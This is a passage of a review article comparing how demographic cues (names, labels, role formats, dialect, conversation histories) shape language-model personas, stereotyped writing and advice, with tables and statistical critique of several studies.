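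Some researchers use demographic labels only to get a wide range of ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm. Labels were unnecessary for this, because every model produced its widest range of answers with another kind of prompt, such as a few sentences about a person's pets and favourite food, a personality type or a star sign.

### Simulated workers rate offensive posts

Giorgi and colleagues asked whether simulated respondents differ from one another in the ways that people do. They started from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 people in the United States rated how offensive they found 15 social media posts, five of them hostile to Black people. Women found those five posts more offensive than men did, and Black participants found them more offensive than White participants did.

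Giorgi and colleagues had GPT-4o play 641 workers in roughly the same proportions of race and gender and judge the same five posts. Each prompt signalled only one attribute, so that race, for instance, could not be confused with politics. In the label condition, the prompt stated the attribute, as in "You are Black / African American" or "You are female". In the name condition, it gave a name, as in "Your name is Mary" or "Your name is Jermaine Washington". Gender names came from lists of popular American names. For race, the researchers combined racially distinctive first names with surnames that census data link clearly to one group.

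They measured group differences with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The table shows their results beside the human figures from Sap and colleagues. Positive numbers mean that women or Black raters found the posts more offensive.

| Difference | People | GPT-4o with labels | GPT-4o with names |
|---|---|---|---|
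| Women compared with men | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Black compared with White raters | 0.30 | 2.15 | Not significant |

Labels also reproduced other known differences. Personas labelled liberal found the posts more offensive than those labelled conservative, as real liberals do. On a second set of posts, which insulted people who use drugs, personas labelled as drug users saw more stigma, as real drug users do. When personas were given names instead, age had no significant effect on how they judged either set of posts, and gender and race had none on how they judged the second. Giorgi and colleagues conclude that labels replicated the human results but names did not.

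That conclusion holds for the direction of the differences but not their size. With explicit labels, the racial gap was about seven times as large as the gap among real people, and the gender gap was nearly three times as large. With names, the gender gap was 0.28, close to the human gap of 0.32, so names gave a better estimate of how much men and women disagree about these posts.

The human and simulated figures are not strictly comparable. Sap and colleagues used a five-point scale, while Giorgi and colleagues counted how many of five posts each simulated worker called offensive. The lack of variety that Wang and colleagues found could also inflate d. If one group calls 0.3 more posts offensive than another, d is 0.3 when scores within each group typically vary by one post, but 2 when they vary by only 0.15 of a post. The label's d of 2.15 could therefore come from a modest difference between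 groups if simulated workers within each group gave nearly the same scores.

The lack of a significant racial difference under names doesn't mean the difference was zero. About 83 of the simulated workers, or 13 percent, were Black. With groups of 83 and 558, the standard error of d is about 0.12. Even if names had produced a gap as large as the human one, a test at the usual 5 percent level would have missed it about one time in four, and Giorgi and colleagues' correction for multiple tests makes a miss more likely. The result does rule out a gap anywhere near as large as the one labels produced.

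The gender gap probably shrank from 0.87 to 0.28 because GPT-4o recognised the gender from the name but gave it less weight, as the argument about relevance predicts. Uncertainty about gender is a less likely explanation, because a drop that large would require GPT-4o to assign a considerable probability to Mary not being a woman. On this one task, names seem to have corrected an exaggerated gender difference, but they may also have erased a real racial difference.

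### Agreement with human raters

A less prominent result from Giorgi and colleagues resembles Wang and colleagues' finding. They measured how well simulated and human raters agreed in their verdicts on posts, using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Black raters, agreement was 0.39 with labelled personas and 0.45 with named ones. It was 0.43 with both kinds of persona for White raters, for women and for men.

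Names did not separate Black from White personas, but they brought the Black personas slightly closer to human raters than labels did. Giorgi and colleagues did not test whether this improvement was larger than chance. One possible explanation is that Black and White participants in the human study largely agreed, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. A model that ignores a Black name and answers as it would for anyone will therefore give ratings fairly close to those of real Black raters, perhaps closer than a model that reacts strongly to the label.

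### Comparing the words that personas use

Giorgi and colleagues also compared named and labelled personas on five questions of opinion, covering Israel and the Palestinians, parenting, immigration, policing and the legalisation of drugs. The policing question, for instance, was "Do you see the police as protectors or enforcers?" The comparison had four steps:

1. GPT-4o answered the question as each of the 641 personas, using labels.
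2. For every phrase of one to three words, Giorgi and colleagues calculated how strongly its frequency was associated with the persona's race. A phrase typical of Black personas received a positive number and one typical of White personas a negative number.
3. They repeated both steps with names, which gave a second list of numbers for the same phrases.
4. They calculated the correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 would mean that the same phrases distinguished Black from White personas under names and labels, and 0 would mean that the two sets of phrases were unrelated.

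The researchers did the same for gender and age. The correlation, averaged over the five questions, was 0.12 for both race and gender and −0.01 for age. The highest figure for race was 0.28, on Israel and the Palestinians. The correlation for age may have been near zero because a first name is a vague guide to someone's age, even though the researchers excluded names that had been popular in more than one decade. Age also had little effect on opinions when the researchers stated it outright.

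The correlation of 0.12 is low, but the correlations for race and gender were also low between two sets of explicitly labelled personas. They compared personas with a single label to personas whose prompt stated all five attributes, and the average correlation was only 0.24 for race and 0.18 for gender, compared with 0.70 for political ideology. The word patterns for race and gender were therefore unstable even when both prompts stated the attribute.

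The correlation also cannot show whether names merely have a weaker effect than labels. If names halved every phrase's association with race, the two lists would still correlate perfectly, because correlation ignores scale. The low correlation must come from random variation, which could hide a weak effect in a list of many thousands of phrases, or from names eliciting different words than labels do.

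This test compares names with labels, not with people, so a low correlation counts against names only if the labels were accurate, and on policing they were not. Personas labelled Black wrote about "police brutality" and "racial profiling". When a second round of GPT-4o classified the answers, being Black had a correlation of 0.65 with seeing the police as enforcers. In the Pew survey that supplied the question, 38 percent of Black and 26 percent of White respondents saw the police as enforcers, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.09 in a sample that is 13 percent Black. Where the named personas disagreed with the labelled ones, they might have been closer to real respondents.

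### How both results can be true

Wang and colleagues measured how closely personas resemble members of a group, and Giorgi and colleagues mainly measured how much personas from different groups differ. A weak signal could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that researchers ask about healthcare and count the answers that mention racial discrimination.

| Who answers | Black women | White women |
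|---|---|---|
| Real members of the group | 20% | 5% |
| Outsiders imitating the group | 60% | 5% |
| Model with labels | 80% | 5% |
| Model with names | 10% | 8% |

Personas labelled as Black women are 60 points from real Black women and 20 points from outsiders' imitations of them, so they more closely resemble the imitations. Personas given names instead are 10 points from real Black women and 50 from the imitations, so names seem to work much better. For White women, where members and imitators agree, changing the cue makes little difference. These results match Wang and colleagues' findings.

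The real gap between Black and White women is 15 points. The model shows a gap of 2 points when the prompts use names and 75 when they use labels, which is far too large but in the right direction. A test of whether the groups differ would easily detect the gap with labels but could miss the gap with names, as in Giorgi and colleagues' ratings.

In the example, names do better in the first comparison because the model barely uses them. They could also do better because they give a more accurate picture of Black women, and the published results don't show which happened. Neither study reports asking the models what race or gender they inferred from each name. Wang and colleagues could settle the question by comparing the gaps between named personas with the gaps between real groups, since real members of all four groups answered their questions on healthcare and guns.

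### Old models and few names

Wang and colleagues' eight names include only four surnames, with the same two used for men and women of each race. An association with "Pierre" or "Washington" could therefore affect the results for both Black men and Black women. Giorgi and colleagues used many more names but only one model and five posts for each rating task. Both studies were in English and took their human answers from the United States. They used names only for Black and White people, so they don't show whether names work for Hispanic or Asian respondents.

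The models are also far less capable than today's, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other four from 2023. Newer models might infer identity from a name more reliably, or their developers might have trained them to ignore it. Wang and colleagues predict that misportrayal and lack of variety will persist as long as developers train models in the same way, but this prediction needs to be tested on newer models.

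No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between named personas and real group members on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is by Lutz and colleagues, who compared names and labels across several role formats but did not collect answers from members of each group and from people imitating them.

Other recent studies compare models with people more generally. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people and models judged the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size, much as labels did for GPT-4o. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 human raters on stereotypes about 50 groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and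 transgender women more negatively than people did, and White heterosexual men more positively. The study measured attitudes towards groups, not answers given as their members, but it suggests that a simulated respondent's errors can still be larger for some groups than others.

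## An experiment crossing names and labels with three role formats

When Wang and colleagues replaced labels with names, they also changed the sentence that put the model in its role, so either change could have affected the answers. Lutz and colleagues varied the two separately, combining each of three cues (a surname with a title, an ordinary label and a structured label) with each of three role formats (direct, third-person and interview). Names made the personas' writing less stereotyped in all five models tested, but brought survey answers closer to those of real people in only one.

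The personas belonged to fifteen groups, one for each combination of five racial or ethnic categories (White, Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic) and three genders (male, female and nonbinary). Each racial or ethnic category had ten surnames, most from the lists that Aher and colleagues compiled. The titles "Mr.", "Ms." and the gender-neutral "Mx." signalled gender. Lutz and colleagues phrased every prompt in two ways, such as "You are" and "Act as", to check that the results did not depend on incidental wording.

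The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-2-32B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-3-27B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. For each group and prompt, each model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. It also answered 100 OpinionQA questions, but only as members of eight groups, because the dataset does not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern people.

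### Self-descriptions and social media bios

Before scoring the writing, Lutz and colleagues deleted any names, pronouns and demographic terms copied from the prompt into the replies. They then counted each group's marked words and measured the semantic diversity of its replies. The table shows the average effect of using names instead of ordinary labels, and of using the interview format instead of the direct one, with the other choices held constant. Fewer marked words and higher diversity count as improvements, and "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

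| Model | Marked words, names | Marked words, interview | Diversity, names | Diversity, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | +0.068 | +0.009 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.021 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.068 | +0.006 (n.s.) |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | +0.034 | +0.030 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.036 | +0.018 |

These changes are large. For Llama-3.3-70B, the regression predicts about 32 marked words in the self-descriptions of Hispanic men under a direct label and about 18 under a name. For White men, it predicts a semantic diversity of 0.24 under a label and 0.31 under a name. Lutz and colleagues also calculated diversity separately for each surname and averaged the results. This gave nearly the same figures, so the greater diversity under names is not simply the result of using ten surnames where the label condition used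 one phrase.

The marked words included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas, "heritage" for most non-White groups, "faith" for Middle Eastern personas and "petite" for Asian women. Lutz and colleagues measured the share of self-descriptions that contained words tied to four stereotypes. Names and the interview format each lowered that share for every stereotype in every model.

Differences between groups also shrank. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had the most stereotyped or least varied descriptions. The standard deviation of marked-word counts across groups fell by 3.2 to 11.4 words with names and by 2.6 to 10.0 with interviews, depending on the model. The gaps in semantic diversity narrowed significantly only in the two OLMo models.

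The interview results for Gemma-3-27B are less reliable than the others. Lutz and colleagues discarded replies in which a model refused to answer or described itself as an AI, and Gemma did this in up to 100 percent of replies for some combinations of prompt and group, especially nonbinary personas in interviews. With fewer texts, words are less likely to reach statistical significance, so part of Gemma's drop in marked words could come from missing data. Missing data cannot explain the drop in Llama-3.3-70B or the OLMo models, which refused or described themselves as AIs in at most 2.4 percent of replies.

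A prompt can reduce stereotyped writing without signaling identity less clearly. The structured label "a person of race 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" identifies the group as clearly as "a Hispanic woman" does, yet it produced 2.1 to 6.3 fewer marked words. That is about a quarter to three quarters of the reduction from names, depending on the model. The interview format also reduced marked words and kept the identity just as clear. A weaker signal of identity may still account for the further reduction under names.

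Some surnames also signalled the wrong identity. Four of the ten surnames for Black personas look French (Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis, Jeanlouis and Desir). Most Americans with these surnames are Black, but the models sometimes treated them as names of people in France. One reply introduced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". A description of a Parisian will contain few American stereotypes about Black people, so it will count as an improvement even though the model has simulated someone else.

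### Whether self-descriptions should differ by group

All these scores rest on the premise that a model should not distinguish people's self-descriptions by race or gender alone. Lutz and colleagues hold this view because race and gender are only part of a person's identity, and they add that there is little evidence that real self-descriptions can be told apart this way. They cite two works for this, one on how transgender people disclose their identity on social media and one on how hard it is to guess gender and age from tweets, so neither directly tests this for race.

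The premise is reasonable for a writing assistant. A user named Ms. Garcia who asks for help with a bio has not asked for it to be about her heritage. But a simulated respondent is meant to resemble real members of a group, and some of them write about their heritage or faith. People may also mention an identity more often when it sets them apart from those around them. If so, real self-descriptions would contain some marked words, and a simulation that produced none would be inaccurate.

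Suppose 20 percent of Hispanic women mention their heritage when asked to describe themselves, compared with 5 percent of White women. A model exaggerates this difference if every woman it portrays under the Hispanic label mentions her heritage. If it instead ignores the surname and has 5 percent of both groups mention their heritage, it erases the difference but gets the best possible score. Measuring semantic diversity does not solve this problem, because a model can ignore the persona and still describe a wide variety of people.

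Lutz and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide whether a text came from a particular group. Names lowered its accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but accuracy generally stayed above 90 percent, which they take as a sign that the texts remained specific to each group. That figure is hard to interpret because, with fifteen groups of equal size, a classifier that always answered "not this group" would be right 93 percent of the time, unless the test used equal numbers of texts from inside and outside the group.

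The writing tasks show that names reduce the differences between groups, and the words that disappear include some plain stereotypes. But the tasks don't show that what remains is accurate. To test that, researchers would need to give real members of each group the same instructions and compare their self-descriptions with the models'.

### Hispanic personas that switched to Spanish

Although every prompt was in English, models often wrote self-descriptions in another language when the label was "Hispanic". Some replies mixed languages, such as a bio that began "Dominicana | Coffee, libros, y buena vibra". Lutz and colleagues assigned each reply to its most probable language, so an English text with a few Spanish words would usually not count as non-English. The table shows the percentage of self-descriptions for Hispanic personas that were not in English.

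| Model | Label, direct | Label, third person | Label, interview | Name, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 72 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 or less |

Lutz and colleagues interpret the switching as a form of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of an ethnic minority as outsiders however long they have lived in a country. They report that no other racial group showed the pattern to a comparable degree. Structured labels caused less switching than ordinary ones, at most 23 percent.

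The idea that names signal ethnicity only weakly is a poor explanation for these results. OLMo-2-32B wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions in another language under the third-person label and none under names. For weak signaling to explain that gap, the model would have to assign almost no probability to a Garcia, Rodriguez or Hernandez being Hispanic. The interview format is also evidence against this explanation, because it states outright that the person is Hispanic, and four of the five models still answered entirely in English. The switching seems to come from an instruction to portray "a Hispanic woman", which leads the model to emphasize her ethnicity.

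Using names doesn't remove the underlying stereotype from every task, though. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) analysed stories that older models wrote about characters with various first names. Claude 2.0 described Maria as a student who had just moved from Mexico and was struggling to learn Spanish, her native language. PaLM 2 made Priya a new employee from India who had to adjust to American working culture. A model can recognise a group from a name and still portray its members as foreigners, even when it writes in English.

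### Survey answers

The survey has a clearer standard because the models' answers can be compared with those of real members of each group. The next table gives the average opinion distance for OLMo-2-7B, the model that came closest to the human answers. Random answers score 0.25.

| Cue | Direct | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
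| Structured label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Names made no visible difference in the direct and third-person formats and did worse than labels in interviews. The only improvement came from combining the interview format with an explicit label, and it was small. On a four-option question, a reduction of 0.02 is equivalent to moving 6 percent of the answers one step along the scale.

In their abstract, Lutz and colleagues write that names and interviews can "help reduce stereotyping and improve alignment". The regressions for all five models support the alignment claim for interviews, but mostly not for names. Negative numbers mean answers moved closer to those of real people.

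| Model | Names instead of labels | Interview instead of direct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 (n.s.) | −0.002 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.001 (n.s.) | −0.006 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.003 (n.s.) | −0.009 |

Names helped only OLMo-2-32B and made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse. The appendix has a more careful conclusion than the abstract, that names did not significantly harm alignment in four of the five models. For OLMo-2-7B, rephrasing the prompt had about as large an effect as replacing labels with names. These regressions estimate a single average effect for interviews across all three cues, so they cannot show whether the other models gained from interviews only when the prompt stated the identity, as OLMo-2-7B did.

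Names brought no gain for OLMo-2-7B in the interview format, which goes against the authorship argument's prediction that they should help most there. One possible reason is that a surname identifies the group less clearly than a label does. Another is that the interviews differed in more than the cue. In the label version, the interviewer asks whether the person is "White, Black, Asian or Hispanic" and the interviewee chooses one, so the prompt contains examples of someone answering multiple-choice questions before the survey question. The name version asks only for a name and a place of residence.

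Several features of the survey test limit what such small differences can show. Lutz and colleagues listed the answer options in a fixed order, which may have influenced the models' choices. They took the answers from the models' probabilities. When they checked this method with OLMo-2-7B, the results differed from 100 written answers per question by an average distance of 0.034, which is small compared with the total distance of 0.14 but larger than the gain from interviews. The baseline was random answers rather than the same model without a persona, so the scores don't show how much any persona prompt improved the model's answers.

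Which groups the models simulated best also depended on the score. In every model, opinion distance was lowest for Black personas and highest for White ones. When Lutz and colleagues checked only whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common answer, most models did best for Asian personas and White women.

### Why two of the largest models scored worse than random

Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had larger average opinion distances than random answers did. Overconfidence is the likely cause for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88 percent of cases. Size alone doesn't explain the problem, since OLMo-2-32B is larger than Gemma-3-27B and beat the random baseline. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found similar overconfidence on test questions, where most models, especially very large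 ones, put almost all their probability on one option.

Post-training makes this worse. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 attempts, yet gave the correct split when asked to describe the distribution. In an OLMo-2 model, errors on similar tasks grew with each stage of post-training. Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. When it simulated 100 personas one at a time, 46 percent of its answers would have had to change to match the public's, compared with 22 percent when it estimated the public's answers in one reply.

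Raising the temperature can correct some of the overconfidence. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that a single adjustment reduced a small Llama model's average distance on OpinionQA from 0.22 to 0.17. Jo used human answers to choose the temperature, so the method needs some real survey data. Lutz and colleagues used each developer's recommended temperature, so their ranking of the five models may partly reflect those settings.

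Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, adjusted the temperature of several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to correct their overconfidence, which greatly improved their fit to OpinionQA. On questions where two groups disagreed, however, the models identified the direction of the difference only 57 to 70 percent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on it 95 percent of the time. Changing the temperature cannot correct these errors because it leaves the order of the groups the same. OLMo-2-7B's lead over Llama-3.3-70B could therefore reflect only lower overconfidence, and is weak evidence that it predicts group differences better.

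### Other models, attributes and prompts

Lutz and colleagues worked only in English, with American surnames and two attributes. The role formats can be used for age, education or politics, which surnames barely signal, but the interview format may not help equally there. Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes and found that their effects on a model's answers often changed when they reworded the prompt, for example by changing whether it addressed the model as the persona. In all six pairs of models they tested, a pattern measured with one wording predicted the effects under another less well than a pattern measured afresh with the new wording.

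Some researchers now mix formats so that no single one determines the result. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, randomly gave each simulated respondent one of three persona formats and shuffled answer options that had no natural order. The respondents simulated by Llama-3.3-70B still clustered around typical sets of answers, leaving many real people in the same demographic groups without a close match.

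## Names, labels, dialect and conversation history compared

Tonneau and colleagues and, separately, Weeber and colleagues ran much larger comparisons that also include conversation histories and, in one case, dialect. Both teams mostly measured the advice a chatbot gives a user, not the opinions it voices as a persona. Tonneau and colleagues adapted all their questions from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), and Weeber and colleagues used it for five of their eight tasks. A typical question asks whether someone with two days of unexplained weight loss should see a doctor. Kearney, Binns and Gal wrote the questions so that the right answer does not depend on who is asking.

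Some of the results should carry over to simulated respondents, namely those on how readily a model infers a group from a name, what else a cue changes in the prompt, and whether two cues for one group have the same effect. The size and direction of the gaps between groups do not carry over, because an ideal adviser would show no gap on these questions. The prompts also do not tell the model to answer as the user, so it might recognise the user's group and rightly ignore it.

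The two uses can involve almost identical text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) puts political survey questions after the biographies of 2,700 invented users and treats changes in the answers as a sign that the model is catering to the user. A persona prompt could contain one of these biographies almost unchanged.

### Dialect and covert stereotypes

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear evidence that implying an identity, in this case through dialect, can have the opposite effect to stating it. The study adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers took tweets in African American Vernacular English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and in Standard American English, and placed each in a sentence like "a person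 who says this tends to be". They compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". For 2,019 of the tweets, they had a translation with the same meaning in the other dialect, so only the dialect differed.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose traits to describe ethnic groups. Across twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the traits associated with the dialect most closely matched the stereotypes from 1933 and were more negative than those recorded in any of the studies. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive.

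Training on human feedback seems to have widened this difference. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the traits linked to the label averaged 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. The traits linked to the dialect averaged −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a change that was not statistically significant.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American Vernacular English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American Vernacular English and 22.8 percent when it was in Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the adjective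 test with Appalachian English and with garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an implied identity is only a weaker version of a stated one. If it were, the dialect should have produced a weaker form of the label's positive associations, but it produced negative ones. Still, the experiment measured what models associate with a speaker, not how they predict that speaker would answer a survey. A model could associate negative traits with a speaker and still predict the speaker's vote correctly.

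### Little evidence on dialect in simulated surveys

No one appears to have published a study that uses dialect to cue simulated survey respondents and checks the answers against those of real speakers. The closest is *Vernacular?* (2024), which instructed models to write in African American Vernacular English and compared the opinions in their responses. The models used stereotyped spellings such as "fo sho" and "dey". Llama-3's responses were slightly negative about law enforcement, and adding examples of the dialect to the prompt could change the opinions. Because the models were told to write in the dialect, the study did not test whether they could infer who was answering from it.

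Other work on dialect addresses different questions. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), models continued interviews in the dialect and people judged whether the continuations sounded authentic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real speakers of both varieties, but on tasks they carried out with an AI agent. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) tested whether a tweet's dialect affects the political position a model attributes to it.

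A dialect cue is also awkward to fit into a survey. If the researcher rewrites the question about journalists in African American Vernacular English, the dialect is the interviewer's, and the model has to infer that the respondent shares it. To show the respondent using the dialect, the researcher has to write earlier answers or remarks for them, and the content of these may influence the next answer more than their grammar does.

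### Four kinds of cue for the same request

Tonneau and colleagues expanded the advice questions into 14,440 requests about healthcare, salaries and the law. Adding the cues produced 14.8 million prompts, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2. A name or label appeared as a stored memory about the user, for instance that the user's name is Tyrone or that the user is a Black male. Conversation histories came before the request, and the dialect cue changed the wording of the request.

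For each request they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue.

They then correlated the shifts from two cues across all the requests in a task. A correlation of 1 would mean the cues raised and lowered the answers to the same requests in the same proportions. The table gives the average correlations across tasks and models.

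| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of conversations for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels | 0.84 |
| Conversation history and the other cues | 0.7 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Users of the same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

The most important result, in the last two rows, is that changing the kind of cue while keeping the user's race affected the pattern of answers more than changing the race while keeping the kind of cue. Labels separated Black from White users somewhat better than the other cues did. The correlation between the two groups' answers was 0.89 with labels, compared with 0.99 with names and conversation histories.

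The high correlation between names and labels is therefore weaker evidence of agreement about race than it seems. Each shift includes the model's reaction to seeing any stored memory about the user, and the 0.98 suggests that this shared reaction makes up most of the shift. Each shift is also calculated by subtracting the same uncued answer, so chance variation in that answer moves all the shifts together and raises the correlations. Chance variation probably lowers the correlation for dialect, because each request had only one dialect version but 100 versions with Black names from each list.

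### Gaps that change direction

The gap between groups is the more useful measure for both surveys and audits. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue in each of nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, the results favoured Black users under one cue and White users under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender gaps also reversed between cues in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one kind of cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4 percent of the time, and about the direction of the gender gap 22.6 percent of the time.

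Many of the gaps that reversed were small. Names and conversation histories usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, and with so many prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations. For the other cues, the gap is between a Black user and a White one, but for dialect it is between a request in African American Vernacular English and an ordinary request with no cue, so it includes any effect of the unusual wording.

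Weeber and colleagues tested six cues on seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Names and labels each appeared either in the system prompt, where a developer gives the model its instructions, or in the user's message. The conversation histories were either real or synthetic. The study used 1,666 questions and ten personas defined by age, gender or race, and collected about 10.5 million responses.

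Eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 comparisons for each cue. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between personas in only one comparison, labels in the user's message in 20, and real conversation histories in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as the histories in only two of those nine. Labels and histories sometimes produced opposite differences between Black and White personas.

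Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a user's statement of race or gender as a request to take it into account, which is the relevance argument again. They also think that text in the user's message has more influence because it comes later. The contrast between 1 and 20 can't separate these explanations, because both the cue and its position change.

Political tasks showed some of the fewest differences between personas. Across the six cues and three attributes, personas differed significantly in 3 of 18 cases on factual questions about politically charged topics and in 3 of 18 on requests for help writing about political issues, compared with 10 of 18 for medical advice. The cues could still matter in an opinion survey. There is good reason for a chatbot to give a liberal and a conservative the same facts, but it may give different opinions when a prompt asks it to speak as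 each of them. When GPT-4o answered as labelled personas in Giorgi and colleagues' study, race had far too much influence on the opinions it gave about the police.

### Correlating answers and correlating shifts

Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, much higher than most of the correlations Tonneau and colleagues found between different kinds of cue. The two findings are compatible because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Almost any model will recommend a doctor more often for chest pain than for a sore throat, whatever it knows about the user. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, which removes most of the agreement due to the question.

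In the invented example below, the first three columns of figures show how often a model recommends seeing a doctor.

| Symptom | No cue | Name | Label | Shift with name | Shift with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 10% | 14% | 16% | +4 | +6 |
| Rash | 30% | 28% | 36% | −2 | +6 |
| Fever | 60% | 64% | 58% | +4 | −2 |
| Chest pain | 90% | 88% | 88% | −2 | −2 |

The answers under the name and the label have a correlation of 0.99, and the four symptoms are in the same order under both. The shifts that the name and the label cause in those answers have a correlation of exactly zero, so one shift does not help predict the other.

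The same problem arises in simulated surveys. If most people say they trust doctors and few say they trust politicians, a model that reproduces this pattern will give answers that correlate highly across cues. To find out whether names and labels produce the same gaps between Black and White Americans, a researcher has to compare those gaps question by question.

### How often a model recognises the group

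Tonneau and colleagues measured cue strength by showing each model the same prompts and asking whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives how often, as a percentage, the model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue. The ranges for names cover the three name lists.

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
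| Dialect | 14.5 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Name | 4.7–11.2 | about 0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Conversation history | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 |

Even the frontier model failed to identify the group for most of the names, although the lists contained only names strongly associated with one group. If names affect the output only through the group the model infers, as the mixture formula assumes, then at these rates names should produce a small fraction of the gap that labels produce.

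This makes the weak-signal explanation more plausible for some of the earlier results. Lutz and colleagues found less stereotyped writing under names in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two of the models in this table. If those models rarely took their named Black personas to be Black, part of the improvement came from simulating people of other races. But the study used surnames with titles, and a surname such as Garcia may signal ethnicity far better than a first name signals that someone is Black.

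The answers also depend on the model's defaults. Without cues, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B classified nearly all prompts as coming from White users, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". A model may also represent a user's group internally without naming it in its answer, so Tonneau and colleagues treat these answers as a measure of behaviour only.

A cue can affect a model's advice without any measurable inference about the user's race. OLMo-2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Compared with ordinary requests, requests in dialect raised the average outcome by 4 percent in one task and 8 percent in another, and lowered it by 8 percent in the third. The wording itself seems to have changed the advice in this model.

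### What else changes with the cue

All four cues change other features of the prompt besides the user's apparent identity. Tonneau and colleagues scored each prompt's reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which is based on sentence length and word complexity. The type of cue accounted for 45 percent of the variation in grade. Conversation histories raised the grade, and dialect lowered it.

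They then estimated how the race that the cue was meant to signal, the race that the model inferred and the reading level each predicted the advice. Reading level was significant in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race in seven. In those seven, inferred race had a larger effect than intended race. For GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239, and intended race with a non-significant difference of $238.

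These regressions do not fully separate the causes. Models inferred "Black" mostly when the prompt contained that label, so the effect of inferred race may partly be an effect of the word itself. Reading level also differs so much between cues that it is partly a proxy for cue type. All three factors together explained little of the variation in advice.

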